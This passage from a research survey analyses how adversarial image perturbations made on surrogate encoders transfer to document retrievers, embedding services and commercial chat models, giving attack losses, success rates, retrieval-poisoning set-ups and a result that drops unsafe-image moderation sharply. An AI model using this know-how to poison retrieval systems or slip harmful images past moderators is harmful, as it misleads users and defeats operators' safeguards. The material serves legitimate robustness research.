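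| Ensemble without the target | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Direct transfer from one surrogate | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

On the first dataset, the attack never put a page first on ColPali or GME, even with full access to the model. We can learn little about transfer from a page that hardly works on the model it was made on, so the only informative transfer rates of zero are for pages made on CLIP. On the second dataset, with full access, universal pages came first for 72% of queries on CLIP, 5% on ColPali and none on GME, while single-query pages came first every time on all three.

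Shereen and colleagues suggest that the modality gap makes CLIP vulnerable. In two-dimensional maps of the embeddings, CLIP's queries form a separate cluster, so one image can be close to all of them. The other two embedders' queries are mixed in with the pages, which leaves no single region for the attacker to target. These maps distort distances, so they are only suggestive. CLIP is also a poor document retriever. Without an attack, it ranked a correct page first for 21% of queries, compared with 58% for GME and 67% for ColPali, so an altered page had less competition. ColPali's scoring rule also matters. When the researchers replaced the maximum in MaxSim with an average, the universal attack's top-1 rate rose from zero to 25%.

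An earlier experiment shows that universal attacks can work on these embedders. In *Document Screenshot Retrievers are Vulnerable to Pixel Poisoning Attacks*, Zhuang, Khramtsova and colleagues (2025) attacked ColPali and DSE, which produces one vector per page. They had full access to both models and optimised only for retrieval. In a collection of 1.2 million pages, a single altered page reached the top ten for 41.9% of unseen queries on DSE and 26.4% on ColPali, and ranked first for 12% and 10%. Their strongest attack had no perturbation bound and left visible noise on the page. They also optimised on about 30,000 queries, while Shereen and colleagues had 80. The apparent robustness of ColPali and GME may therefore owe a lot to the tight bound, joint loss or small number of queries that Shereen and colleagues used.

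### Whether the set-up prevented transfer

The same features could have weakened transfer. The bound of 8/255 is half that of the original illusion experiments. Shereen and colleagues chose it because it was enough to fool CLIP with full access, but transfer may need a larger one. The joint loss also requires one small perturbation to affect both retrieval and generation. They note that the optimisation couldn't balance the two on ColPali and GME, but they don't report a run with retrieval alone.

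Ju, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FAIRP*, removed both restrictions and still found little transfer. Their attack alters photos so that a search system returns them for unrelated questions. It has no target answer and no fixed bound on the alterations, although the loss penalises visible changes and keeps an automatic captioner's description of the photo accurate. They attacked three CLIP-style retrievers, adding three altered photos per question to a collection of about 480,000 records. When they tested the photos on a retriever other than the one used to make them, at least one altered photo reached the top three results for only 3% of questions.

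That rate probably understates how well the images themselves transferred, because half the weight in each record's embedding came from the automatic caption, which the attacker didn't control. In a test by Ju and colleagues with the same retriever but a different dataset, altered photos reached the top three for 85% to 99% of questions when the system compared only images, and for 18% to 27% when captions had equal weight. With a less favourable retriever, a caption could easily hide a moderate amount of transfer.

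A medical experiment suggests that a perturbation limit of 8/255 can be enough for transfer when the task is easier. In *Medusa*, Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025) altered chest X-rays of healthy patients so that a retrieval system would find pneumonia reports and a generator would diagnose pneumonia. They used medical image–text models and a general CLIP model as surrogates, and tested the X-rays on three other medical models. At 8/255, the attack succeeded on 98% of X-rays with PMC-CLIP as the retriever, 66% with BiomedCLIP and 63% with MONET.

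Half of the 2,000 reports in that collection described pneumonia, so the X-ray only had to move towards one of two large groups, whereas an altered page in the ViDoRe experiment had to outrank 1,000 others for one specific query. Shang and colleagues also judged success by the final diagnosis rather than the rank of any one report. Within their experiment, however, raising the perturbation bound from 2/255 to 32/255 increased success with MONET from 14% to 87%. The attack method also mattered. Two simpler ensemble attacks reached only 2% with MONET at 8/255, though they did nearly as well as Medusa with PMC-CLIP.

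Differences in image resolution may also hinder transfer on document pages. The two retrievers attacked in *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices* resize pages to different resolutions before encoding them. Tiny pixel changes that work at one resolution may blur away at another, while the printed text stays legible. Shereen and colleagues didn't test this, and they leave the effects of JPEG compression to future work.

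Their success measure could also hide partial transfer. An altered page that rose from 900th place to 20th on a held-out embedder would still count as a failure. Hubs showed this kind of partial transfer on the ResNets. A better test would optimise retrieval alone at 16/255 and record each page's similarity and rank on the held-out embedder.

### Embedders with a common ancestor

None of these tests covers transfer between two embedders built on the same vision-language model, though such pairs are easy to find. The DSE checkpoint that Zhuang and colleagues attacked comes from a Qwen2 model with two billion parameters, as does GME. *MLLMCLIP* (2026) lists another such embedder, a version of VLM2Vec built on Qwen2-VL-2B. It also lists two sizes of Qwen3-VL-Embedding, which shares its base model family with Tomoro-ColQwen3-8B.

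If lineage matters as much as it did for ImageBind and OpenCLIP, adversarial pages made using DSE might also fool GME. But fine-tuning can break transfer, as it did with the final AudioCLIP checkpoint, and turning a chat model into an embedder changes what its output vectors are for. An attacker could test this quickly, since Zhuang and colleagues, with full access to DSE, needed about ten minutes on one H100 graphics card to make a page for it.

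Attackers may also be able to find out which embedder a system uses. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) shows that carefully chosen queries can identify the embedding model from a list of candidates, even if the attacker sees only which documents the system returns, not their order or scores. If the model is open, the attacker can then download it and attack it with full access. The ensemble that includes the target is therefore less artificial than it may seem, although an attacker who has identified the model would do better to drop the other surrogates.

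Mixed ensembles are another option. *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes* (Balakrishnan and Mendapara, 2026) combined Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B with JinaCLIP v2, CLIP and SigLIP, but tested the resulting images on chat models rather than on an embedder outside the ensemble.

### Pages that only need to look relevant

The attacks that worked best without access to the embedder used no gradients. Shereen and colleagues gave GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash the target query and the desired answer and asked for an image that a search system would retrieve for that query. Gemini's images ranked first in all five attempts with CLIP and GME and in three of five with ColPali. On GME and ColPali, they did at least as well as the gradient attack with full access to the embedder.

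The content of these images is visible, and they rank high because the embedders can read the text on them, so they are not illusions. The printed prompt names CLIP as the embedder, so the setting wasn't strictly black-box, but this probably helped little, since the images did just as well on GME. Embedders that read documents better may even be more vulnerable to this attack.

The pages also had to steer the generators' answers. When Shereen and colleagues gave Gemini's pages directly to the generators, the answers' average similarity to the attacker's answer was 0.40 to 0.55. Pages from the failed transfer attacks scored about 0.47, so Gemini's pages had hardly any effect on the answers. GPT-5's pages ranked lower in retrieval but steered the answers better, with similarities from 0.63 to 0.88.

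The method also works only for narrow targets. With two unrelated queries, the generated pages ranked first 48% of the time. With a group of five related queries the rate was 1%, and in the universal attack no generated page ranked in the top five. The five related queries were harder than the two unrelated ones, but the five-query pages also had to make the generator refuse to answer, and a page that mostly displays a refusal has little to do with any of the queries.

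In *Vis-Poison*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to photos. They started with a photo that correctly answers a question and used an image-editing model to change only the detail that determines the answer. For a question about the thickness of a bird's beak, for example, the attacker would edit only the beak. The edited photo stays relevant to the question but supports a wrong answer. The researchers made 4,416 such photos and tested a random sample of 1,260, adding each to a collection of 30,000 ordinary photos from either MS COCO or Flickr30k.

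| Embedder | First among MS COCO photos | First among Flickr30k photos |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 67% | 71% |
| SigLIP | 77% | 75% |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B | 84% | 88% |

The newest embedder was the most vulnerable, whereas Shereen and colleagues found the reverse with pixel perturbations. An edited photo is still a good match for the question, so a better embedder is more likely to return it. The attacker doesn't need surrogate models or queries to the target, and the same photo works on all three embedders. Across these embedders and six generators, the complete system gave the attacker's answer 46% to 64% of the time.

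The edited photo faced little competition, though, because the questions came from another dataset, WebQA, and few photos in MS COCO or Flickr30k would help to answer them. The original, unedited photo doesn't seem to have been in the collection either. In a real collection with several good photos of the same bird, the edited one would have no particular advantage over the others. An attacker could add a pixel perturbation to push it ahead of them, but would then need that perturbation to transfer.

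## Closed chat models attacked through CLIP surrogates

The best direct evidence on a commercial embedding service is still the 3% of illusions that transferred to Titan unchanged. Researchers have run far more transfer tests on commercial chat models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini. These models also need an encoder to take in images, and their makers keep it hidden, so the attacker must use surrogates here too.

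The evidence is indirect because a chat model returns text instead of an embedding. Zhang, Bai and colleagues explain in *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) that a perturbation must change the hidden encoder's output, and that this change must then carry through to the language model and alter its answer. A wrong description suggests that the perturbation fooled the encoder, but a correct one doesn't rule this out.

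### Moving one image towards another

Most of these attacks share a design. The attacker takes a source image x, say a butterfly, and a target image z, say a man in bed with cats, and looks for a perturbation δ that solves

maximise Σ_k cos[E_image,k(A(x + δ)), E_image,k(B(z))], with every entry of δ between −ε and ε

where k runs over the surrogates, usually three CLIP models. A and B each cut out a random part of an image and enlarge it. Because the crops change at every step, the perturbation can't rely on exactly where an encoder's patches fall. The target is an image, so unlike an illusion, the attack doesn't have to cross the modality gap.

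To measure success, researchers ask the chat model to describe both the altered image and the target image. A language model then rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 usually counts as a success. Under the rating instructions, a score of 0.5 to 0.7 means that the descriptions have the same subject but details are missing or the perspective differs.

*One Attack to Fool Them All*, from September 2026, presents a stronger version called O-Attack. It compares the images in several late layers of each surrogate instead of only at the output, and randomly switches off parts of the surrogates as it runs. Its loss also penalises variance between surrogates and crops. The simple ensemble loss is the same for cosines of 0.9 and 0.1 as for two cosines of 0.5, but O-Attack's loss is lower for the second pair because its variance is zero instead of 0.16.

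O-Attack also uses text, pulling the image towards five captions of the target and away from five captions of the source. Without the captions, its average success fell from 81.4% to 64.2%. The Proxy Targeted Attack also did better with several descriptions of its target than with one.

The 81.4% is an average over six chat models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Grok, Qwen 3.5 and Kimi K2.5. FOA-Attack, an earlier method, averaged 46.2% with the same three surrogates. MPCAttack averaged 69.7% with five or six surrogates (the paper gives both numbers), including two from outside the CLIP family. O-Attack still reached 60.0% with a single surrogate. How an attacker uses surrogates can therefore matter more than their number, which fits the small gains X-Transfer got from its largest pools.

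### Results by chat model

A few months earlier, Yuan, Mao and colleagues had presented FRA-Attack in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026). The attack smooths the gradient before each step, on the theory that the finest detail is mostly specific to the surrogate. It multiplies each gradient component by (1 − d)^1.5, where d is the component's spatial frequency, from 0 for the coarsest to 1 for the finest. This keeps 85% of a component at d = 0.1 and 35% at d = 0.5.

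Yuan and colleagues used 1,000 image pairs and the same three surrogates as O-Attack. They list 15 victims, but only 12 are distinct models, because they tested three both with and without extended reasoning. Both papers limit perturbations to 16/255.

| Chat model | FRA-Attack | O-Attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 46.9% | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.5% | 77.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.8% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.9% | 81.6% |
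| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.4% | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.8% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | – | 80.9% |
| Grok | – | 85.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 | – | 83.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 69.0% | 79.7% |
| GLM-4.6V | 87.1% | 84.7% |
| Step 3.7 | – | 70.6% |
| MiniMax M3 | – | 64.6% |
| MiMo V2.5 | – | 62.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 80.6% | 88.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 77.6% | – |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 57.3% | 88.4% |
| Gemma 3 (27B for FRA-Attack, 12B for O-Attack) | 28.0% | 71.4% |

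FRA-Attack's rates range from 28.0% to 87.1%. O-Attack's range from 62.3% to 85.7% on the ten models its paper calls frontier commercial models. On 14 other models, they range from 49.2% (ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Lite) to 95.5% (LLaVA v1.6). The commercial group includes some models with public weights, such as Kimi K2.5, but O-Attack did equally well on the closed GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok models.

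Chance matches between descriptions can explain little of this, because the weakest attacks in both papers hardly ever exceeded 4% on any model except the larger Gemma 3. Weak attacks scored 9% to 16% on that model, so FRA-Attack's 28.0% there is less impressive than it looks.

The open models use encoders from the CLIP, AIMv2 and SigLIP families, according to Yuan and colleagues. The attack succeeded on most of these models, which shows that a targeted perturbation made on CLIP can affect encoders that other teams trained separately. The original transfer matrix left that question unanswered.

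O-Attack scores about 15 points higher on average than FRA-Attack on the six models tested in both papers. Part of this gap probably comes from differences between the two papers' tests, because FOA-Attack also scored about five points higher in the O-Attack paper than in the FRA-Attack paper.

Extended reasoning didn't protect the chat models. It changed FRA-Attack's success rate by less than three percentage points on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. O-Attack's success rate on GPT-5.5 rose from 64% without reasoning to 70% with high effort. The language model has only its encoder's output to reason from, so it can't easily recover what the perturbation hid.

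### What changes the success rate

The similarity threshold makes a large difference. Yuan and colleagues report FRA-Attack's results at four levels:

| Similarity must exceed | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 75.4% | 94.2% | 84.4% |
| 0.5 | 44.5% | 76.8% | 50.8% |
| 0.7 | 26.8% | 58.5% | 32.5% |
| 0.9 | 3.8% | 12.1% | 4.0% |

Most successes are therefore partial. In one example from the O-Attack paper, the source image shows a motorboat and the target shows sheep in a grassy field. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described three sheep looking out of a red truck with a Yamaha boat on top. The judge gives most weight to the main subject, so a mixed description like this can still count as a success.

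Success rates also rise with the perturbation bound. O-Attack's average across six models was 47.7% at 8/255, 67.3% at 12/255 and 81.4% at 16/255. In tests on 100 image pairs and three closed models, FRA-Attack succeeded 4.0% of the time at 4/255, 28.3% at 8/255, 60.0% at 16/255 and 80.0% at 32/255. Single-target illusions on ImageBind succeeded 93% of the time at 1/255 with full access to the model, so transfer needs much larger perturbations.

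Making a model misdescribe an image is easier than making it describe a target the attacker chose. With three CLIP surrogates and an average bound of 8/255, Xinwei Zhang and colleagues made GPT-5.4 misdescribe 81.7% of images. O-Attack made GPT-5.4 describe the attacker's target 52% of the time at 8/255.

FRA-Attack transferred better with more optimisation, as its success rate rose from 29.0% after 50 steps to 60.0% after 300 and 62.3% after 500. The original illusion experiments stopped at 300 steps, probably to avoid overfitting, but FRA-Attack may overfit less because it uses random crops and smoothed gradients. Using several surrogates was more important than adding steps. When Yuan and colleagues used only ViT-B/16, the smallest-patch OpenAI model of their three, success fell to 6% on GPT-5.4, 23% on Claude and 14% on Gemini.

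JPEG compression, which stopped most of the original illusions, had almost no effect on FRA-Attack, but a slight blur cut its success rate to 3% on GPT-5.4, 22% on Gemini 3 Flash and 29% on Claude Opus 4.6. Yuan and colleagues didn't adapt the attack to the blur, so an attacker who expected it might do better.

### Different papers, different rates

*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) presents VISTA, an attack that covers parts of the source image and asks an open chat model to describe what remains. Changes in the descriptions show which regions matter most, and VISTA concentrates the perturbation there. With eight surrogates and a threshold of 0.3, it succeeded on 93% of 100 image pairs against GPT-5, 81% against Gemini 3.5 Flash and 64% against Claude Sonnet 4.6. Published success rates for the same attack can differ widely.

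In the same tests, FOA-Attack succeeded on only 20% of pairs with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Yuan and colleagues measured 82.2% for the same attack, model and threshold. Chance can't explain the gap, since the 95% interval for 20 successes in 100 is 13% to 29%. The surrogates may have differed, or the service may have processed the images differently. Results also differ on which companies' models are easiest to fool. Claude was the hardest of the three to fool with VISTA, but the Claude models were the easiest closed models to fool with FRA-Attack.

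VISTA can also probe the chat model under attack instead of an open one, which takes 121 queries per image. This raised its success rates by four to six points, to 97%, 85% and 70%. With 100 pairs, gains of that size could be due to chance, so the queries may have added little to what the surrogates achieved alone.

### A small test of four encoders

Results on closed models don't show how much the hidden encoder matters, but *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* gives a rough indication using a different task. A shopping agent sees a screenshot with a cheap and an expensive item and must click the cheaper one. The attacker changes the expensive item's picture by at most 8/255 to make the agent choose it. The attack succeeded 82% of the time on CLIP ViT-L/14, 52% on EVA-CLIP, 45% on SigLIP and 39% on InternViT. The paper describes these figures as rounded and preliminary.

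The 82% equals the paper's main result with full access, so it is probably a white-box reference rather than a transfer rate. If so, changing the encoder lowers the attack's success rate by 30 to 43 percentage points. The remaining success appears to come mostly from the attack, because agents in the main experiment chose the expensive item only 4% of the time when it was unaltered.

The surrogates in this experiment were two complete vision-language models, Qwen-VL and LLaVA-1.6. Attacks using both succeeded 41% of the time on GPT-4o, 39% on Gemini 1.5 Pro and 35% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With Qwen-VL alone, the rates were 13%, 11% and 9%. The test was simplified to one click per screenshot, and the attacker knew the page layout, so these rates don't measure how often a live shopping agent would buy the wrong item.

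### Why image jailbreaks fail to transfer

A jailbreak makes a chat model comply with a request it would normally refuse. Attackers who have the model's weights can use images to do this. In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) used such images to get harmful information from Chameleon models for 72.5% of prompts. These models convert images into tokens much like those for text. The images also worked better than text jailbreaks optimised for the same goal.

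Transferring such images is much harder. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) used a set of more than 40 models to test whether images could jailbreak models they hadn't used in the attack. They found partial transfer only between models that started from identical weights and differed in how much later training they received or what data it used. Even then, the images didn't transfer between models trained in one stage and models trained in two. Schaeffer and colleagues infer that how the encoder's output enters the language model is critical.

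These failures are consistent with the high rates for captions because the two attacks have different goals. To get a false description, the attacker only has to make the encoder's output resemble that of another image. The language model then describes what it receives, as usual. CLIP is a useful surrogate because its encoder also learned to recognise cats, boats and sheep.

A jailbreak has to change how the language model behaves. Whether the model refuses depends on its own training, and a CLIP encoder has nothing equivalent to optimise against. The attacker therefore optimises the image through a complete vision-language model, and the result may depend on how that particular language model processes unusual image vectors. An illusion against an embedding service is closer to the captioning attack, since it only has to move the encoder's output, so the jailbreak failures are weak evidence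 that illusions won't transfer.

False descriptions can still cause harm. *One Attack to Fool Them All* also tested chat models as image moderators. Without the attack, GPT-5.5 detected 76.3% of the unsafe images and Claude Opus 4.8 detected 65.7%. The perturbation cut these shares to 9.1% and 1.0%. The models described violent scenes as harmless and approved them, rather than agreeing to break a rule.

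### From a wrong caption to a search result

A wrong caption doesn't show that an embedding service would rank the image highly for a chosen text, because the caption test doesn't compare the image with genuine matches. If Claude describes sheep in a truck with a boat on top, its encoder has probably produced an embedding between those of the two images. A search for "sheep in a field" might still return a hundred real photos of sheep first.

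A chat model typically passes many patch vectors to its language model, which can identify a sheep from some and a boat from others, whereas a service such as Titan returns one vector for the whole image. A perturbation that changes enough patches to alter a chat model's description may not move that single vector close to the target text.

A company may use different encoders in its chat and embedding models. O-Attack succeeded 73.1% of the time on Amazon's chat model Nova 2 Lite, but that result doesn't establish whether it would work on Titan or Amazon's newer embedding model.

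The chat results suggest that Titan's 3% success rate could reflect the attack as much as the encoder. The illusions tested on Titan came from a basic attack without random crops. AttackVLM, an early method that also matches CLIP features without random crops, succeeded at most 1% of the time on the six closed models tested by Yuan and colleagues, while FRA-Attack reached 45% to 77%.

Researchers could check this directly by embedding the altered images from these experiments and comparing them with captions of the source and target. At Titan's price, embedding 1,000 images would cost six cents.

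## What the cases share and why transfer succeeds or fails

The table compares the six sets of experiments, counting only attacks computed wholly on surrogates. A relative is an encoder from the target's lineage.

| Case | Surrogates | Target | Relative among surrogates | Goal | ε | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illusions | OpenCLIP-ViT | ImageBind | Yes, perhaps a copy | Chosen label | 16/255 | 100% |
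| Illusions | OpenCLIP-RN50 | AudioCLIP, partly trained | Yes | Chosen label | 16/255 | 88% |
| Illusions | One open encoder | Encoder from the other lineage | No | Chosen label | 16/255 | 0–1% |
| Titan | OpenCLIP | Titan | Unknown | Chosen label | 16/255 | 3% |
| Hubs | Three open encoders | ImageBind or OpenCLIP-ViT | Yes, perhaps a copy | First for any caption | 16/255 | 76–77% |
| Hubs | Three open encoders | AudioCLIP or OpenCLIP-RN50 | Yes | First for any caption | 16/255 | 0.1–0.2% |
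| Hubs, Pinecone | OpenCLIP-ViT | OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/32 | Probably not | Top five for any bird photo | 16/255 | 32% |
| X-Transfer | Pool of 64 CLIP encoders | Nine other CLIP encoders | For up to four of the nine | Chosen text, ImageNet | 12/255 | 57% |
| Document pages | One or two embedders | A different embedder | No | Top five for one query | 8/255 | 0% |
| Chat models | Three CLIP encoders | Ten commercial models | Unknown | Description of a chosen image | 16/255 | 62–86% |

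These rates measure different things, so a hub's 77% can't be compared directly with an illusion's 88%. Targeted attacks transfer well within a lineage and mostly fail outside it. The closed chat models are the main exception, though X-Transfer and the Pinecone test also had partial success outside the lineage. Having a relative of the target among the surrogates doesn't guarantee success, since hubs failed on both ResNets, and illusions failed on the fully trained AudioCLIP. The relative has to have stayed close to the target, and the attack needs some margin.

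### Why the chat models stand out

Part of the difference comes from the test, since a description only has to resemble the chosen image, whereas an altered page or hub has to outrank genuine matches. The attack method also matters a great deal. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, M-Attack averaged 36.2% and O-Attack averaged 77.1% on the same ten commercial models, using the same three surrogates. AnyAttack, which trains a network to generate perturbations, averaged only 2.1% with three slightly different surrogates. The basic attack used in the original matrix may therefore partly explain its failures between lineages.

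The high rates also aren't limited to one generation of chat models. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports an average rate of 66.7% on three GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. MPCAttack, the strongest earlier method on these models, averaged 45.2%.

The attacks also don't depend on asking the model for a description. When Nie and colleagues, who developed O-Attack, asked six chat models questions about altered photos, average accuracy fell from 60.7% to 16.1%. The same kind of perturbation works with different prompts, which suggests that it changes what the encoder passes on rather than exploiting how the language model responds to one instruction.

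### Gradients that point the same way

The simplest explanation of transfer looks at what a small perturbation does to the target's loss. Let L_T be that loss, for an illusion 1 minus the cosine with the attacker's text, and let g_T be its gradient with respect to the image's colour values. For a small δ,

L_T(x + δ) ≈ L_T(x) + g_T · δ

An attacker without access to g_T has to step against the surrogate's gradient g_S instead. A step of length η then lowers the target's loss by about

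η · ‖g_T‖ · cos(g_S, g_T)

With full access, a step of the same size would lower the target's loss by η · ‖g_T‖, so the cosine between the two gradients is the share of the effect that transfers. If the cosine is zero, the perturbation has no effect on the target, and if it is negative, the perturbation pushes the image away from the attacker's text.

Illusions use only the signs of the gradient, so transfer depends on how often the two encoders' signs agree. Suppose every colour value matters equally and the signs match for 53% of them. The other 47% work against the attack, leaving a net effect of 6%, or about one sixteenth, of the full-access effect. A transferred perturbation of 16/255 would then affect the target about as much as a full-access perturbation of 1/255, which fooled ImageBind 93% of the time.

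Very slight agreement could therefore be enough if the attacker uses a larger perturbation. By the same arithmetic, the near-zero rates between lineages suggest that the perturbations had almost no useful agreement with the target. This is only a rough guide, because real attacks take hundreds of steps and the gradients change between steps.

Yu and colleagues measured gradient agreement directly, although for untargeted attacks. They made perturbations on a surrogate, CLIP's ViT, using ordinary photos, random noise or an average of the dataset's images, then added them to ordinary photos. All three kinds fooled the surrogate. On ALBEF and TCL, the less similar targets, the perturbations made without a real photo lost more of their effect, and their gradients agreed less with the targets'. On CLIP's convolutional encoder, their gradients agreed better and the perturbations transferred better.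 This supports the gradient account, though a comparison across three targets can't rule out other causes.

Lineage affects transfer because related encoders start from the same weights, and the weights determine the gradients. If OpenCLIP-ViT and ImageBind have identical image and text encoders, their gradients are also identical, with a cosine similarity of 1. Fine-tuning changes the weights and can gradually make the gradients diverge. That would explain why illusions worked on the early AudioCLIP checkpoint but not on the final one.

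The untargeted version of X-Transfer can move an image's embedding in any direction away from the original, which makes it less surprising that perturbations made on ordinary image classifiers also disrupted CLIP. An unaltered image has a cosine similarity of 1 with itself, the maximum, so the gradient there is zero. This may be why Huang and colleagues start from a random perturbation.

### What averaging removes

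Ensembles help if the surrogates' gradients have something in common. Suppose the gradient of surrogate k is

g_k = s + r_k

where s is a component shared by all encoders, including the target, and r_k is specific to that surrogate. The average gradient of K surrogates is s + (1/K) · Σ_k r_k. If the specific components all have length r and are perpendicular to one another and to s, their average has length r/√K. The shared component keeps its full length.

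The target's gradient also has a specific component. If this too has length r, the cosine between the average gradient and the target's is

s² / √[(s² + r²/K) · (s² + r²)]

with s now standing for the length of the shared component. Take s = 1 and r = 3, so that most of each gradient is specific to its encoder. The cosine is 0.10 with one surrogate, 0.18 with four, 0.25 with 16 and 0.30 with 64. Even an unlimited number would only bring it to 0.32, because the attacker can't average away the target's own component. X-Transfer's gains shrank in a similar way as its pool grew, although ceiling effects and near-duplicate encoders also contributed.

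The calculation assumes that the specific components are unrelated. Near-copies such as ImageBind and OpenCLIP-ViT have almost the same r_k, so including both gives that component more weight instead of cancelling it. Averaging also can't help when the models have hardly any shared component, which may be what happened with CLIP, ColPali and GME on document pages. The ensemble of two OpenCLIP models didn't depend on the shared component, because each target also shared a specific component with the related model in the ensemble.

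Some visible evidence suggests that averaging favours features with recognisable content. As Huang and colleagues added surrogates, the patterns in their perturbations became clearer and success rates rose. O-Attack's perturbations contain cleaner outlines of the target objects, while those of several weaker attacks look more like fragmented noise. The shared component may therefore include shapes and textures that many encoders learn to recognise. However, encoders don't always match these features to what people see in them. CLIP encoders matched some of Huang and colleagues' building-like patterns to unrelated things, such as cheese.

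### Attacks on pixels and attacks on representations

In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue that transfer depends on where the attacker makes the change. In their account, changes to a model's input can transfer because different models receive the same input, while changes to its internal representation generally transfer only if the models' representations line up geometrically.

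Their mathematical example has two networks that always give the same output. The first turns an input x into a representation φ(x), a vector of H numbers, and multiplies it by a vector of output weights w:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

The second transforms the representation with an invertible matrix Q and adjusts its output weights to compensate:

φ₂(x) = Q⁻¹φ(x) and w₂ = Qᵀw

Its output is (Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · QQ⁻¹φ(x) = w · φ(x), the same as before. This holds for every input, including x + δ, so an attack on the input transfers perfectly.

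Now suppose the attacker adds a vector d to the representation instead. The first network's output changes by w · d. The second network's output changes by

w₂ · d = (Qᵀw) · d = w · (Qd)

The two changes are equal only if Q happens to preserve d's effect on the output. With a limit on the length of d, the strongest attack on the first network points along w. If Q is a rotation or reflection, the share of that attack's effect that reaches the second network is

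R = w · (Qw) / ‖w‖²

which is the cosine of the angle between w and Qw.

If Q is chosen at random from all rotations and reflections, Qw is equally likely to point in any direction. R then averages zero, and half the time the attack pushes the second network's output the wrong way. The average of |R| is about √(2/(πH)), which is 0.035 at 512 dimensions, so about 3.5% of the effect's size remains on average. The chance that |R| reaches 0.2 is below one in ten thousand.

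Isha Gupta and colleagues found the same contrast in trained networks. They trained ten ResNet-18 classifiers on the same data with different random seeds. Perturbations of the input worked nearly as well on unseen classifiers as on those used to make them, while perturbations of internal layers mostly failed to transfer. The first internal layer was a partial exception, perhaps because the networks differed little at that depth.

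They also attacked language models by inserting 80 optimised vectors before the prompt. These vectors rarely worked on independently developed models, but often transferred between 13 versions of one Llama model. The versions were the starting model and checkpoints from three fine-tuning runs. The average cosine similarity between corresponding representations was above 0.9 within this group and below 0.05 between independent models.

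The argument may also explain why image jailbreaks fail to transfer. In many vision-language models, a small network called a projector converts the image encoder's output into vectors for the language model. Isha Gupta and colleagues found no pair of models with similar image representations after this conversion. When they optimised the converted vectors directly, the attacks did transfer. They therefore suggest that an image affects the language model more like a change to its internal representation than like an ordinary input. Attacks that produce false descriptions avoid this problem because each model's projector converts the altered photo as it would any photo of the target.

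By this classification, an illusion is an input attack, because the attacker changes pixels. But the theory establishes only that input attacks *can* transfer. In the mathematical example, transfer is perfect because the networks respond identically to every input, including altered ones. The ten ResNets, which shared an architecture and training data, came close to this. OpenCLIP's ViT and ResNet give many ordinary images the same labels, but evidently respond differently to illusions.

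### Rotating the embedding space

Isha Gupta and colleagues' derivation extends naturally to illusions, which they don't discuss. Let φ(x) be an image's embedding and w the embedding of the target text. If both have length 1, the output w · φ(x) is their cosine similarity. When Q is a rotation, Q⁻¹ = Qᵀ, so the second network applies the same rotation to the image and text embeddings.

Rotating all embeddings together leaves every cosine between them unchanged. Suppose an illusion has the embedding (0.8, 0.6), the target text has (1, 0) and a rival text has (0, 1). The illusion's cosine is 0.8 with the target and 0.6 with the rival, so zero-shot classification returns the target label. Rotating all three embeddings 90 degrees anticlockwise sends each point (a, b) to (−b, a) without changing either cosine.

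| | Illusion | Target text | Rival text | Cosine with target | Cosine with rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.8, 0.6) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Everything turned | (−0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Only the image turned | (−0.6, 0.8) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | −0.6 | 0.8 |

Rotating all the embeddings together preserves the illusion, but rotating only the image embeddings breaks it and would also cause ordinary photos to be mislabeled. Two working encoder pairs therefore couldn't differ in this way, so a mismatched rotation can't explain why illusions fail to transfer between OpenCLIP's ViT and ResNet. The cause must be in how the networks map altered pixels to embeddings.

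Orientation matters when an attacker tampers with the embeddings themselves. If an attacker made a vector with one encoder and inserted it into a database built with another, the vector would point in an essentially arbitrary direction. An altered image doesn't have this problem, because the target encoder embeds it in the same space as the texts.

### How similar separate embedding spaces are

Real encoders do seem to differ by something close to a shared rotation, at least on ordinary inputs. Gupta, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning*, compared OpenAI's CLIP models with a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M, with SigLIP and with FLAVA, another image–text model. For each pair, they looked for the rotation or reflection Q that best mapped one model's image embeddings onto the other's:

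minimise ‖E₂ − Q · E₁‖², with QᵀQ = I

where the columns of E₁ and E₂ are the two models' embeddings of the same images, after subtracting each model's average embedding. On photos of pets, this raised the average cosine between corresponding image embeddings from near zero to about 0.8 to 0.9. The same Q also brought the text embeddings much closer together, although no text had gone into fitting it. A map fitted on pets even worked on Caltech-101, a collection of photos of varied objects.

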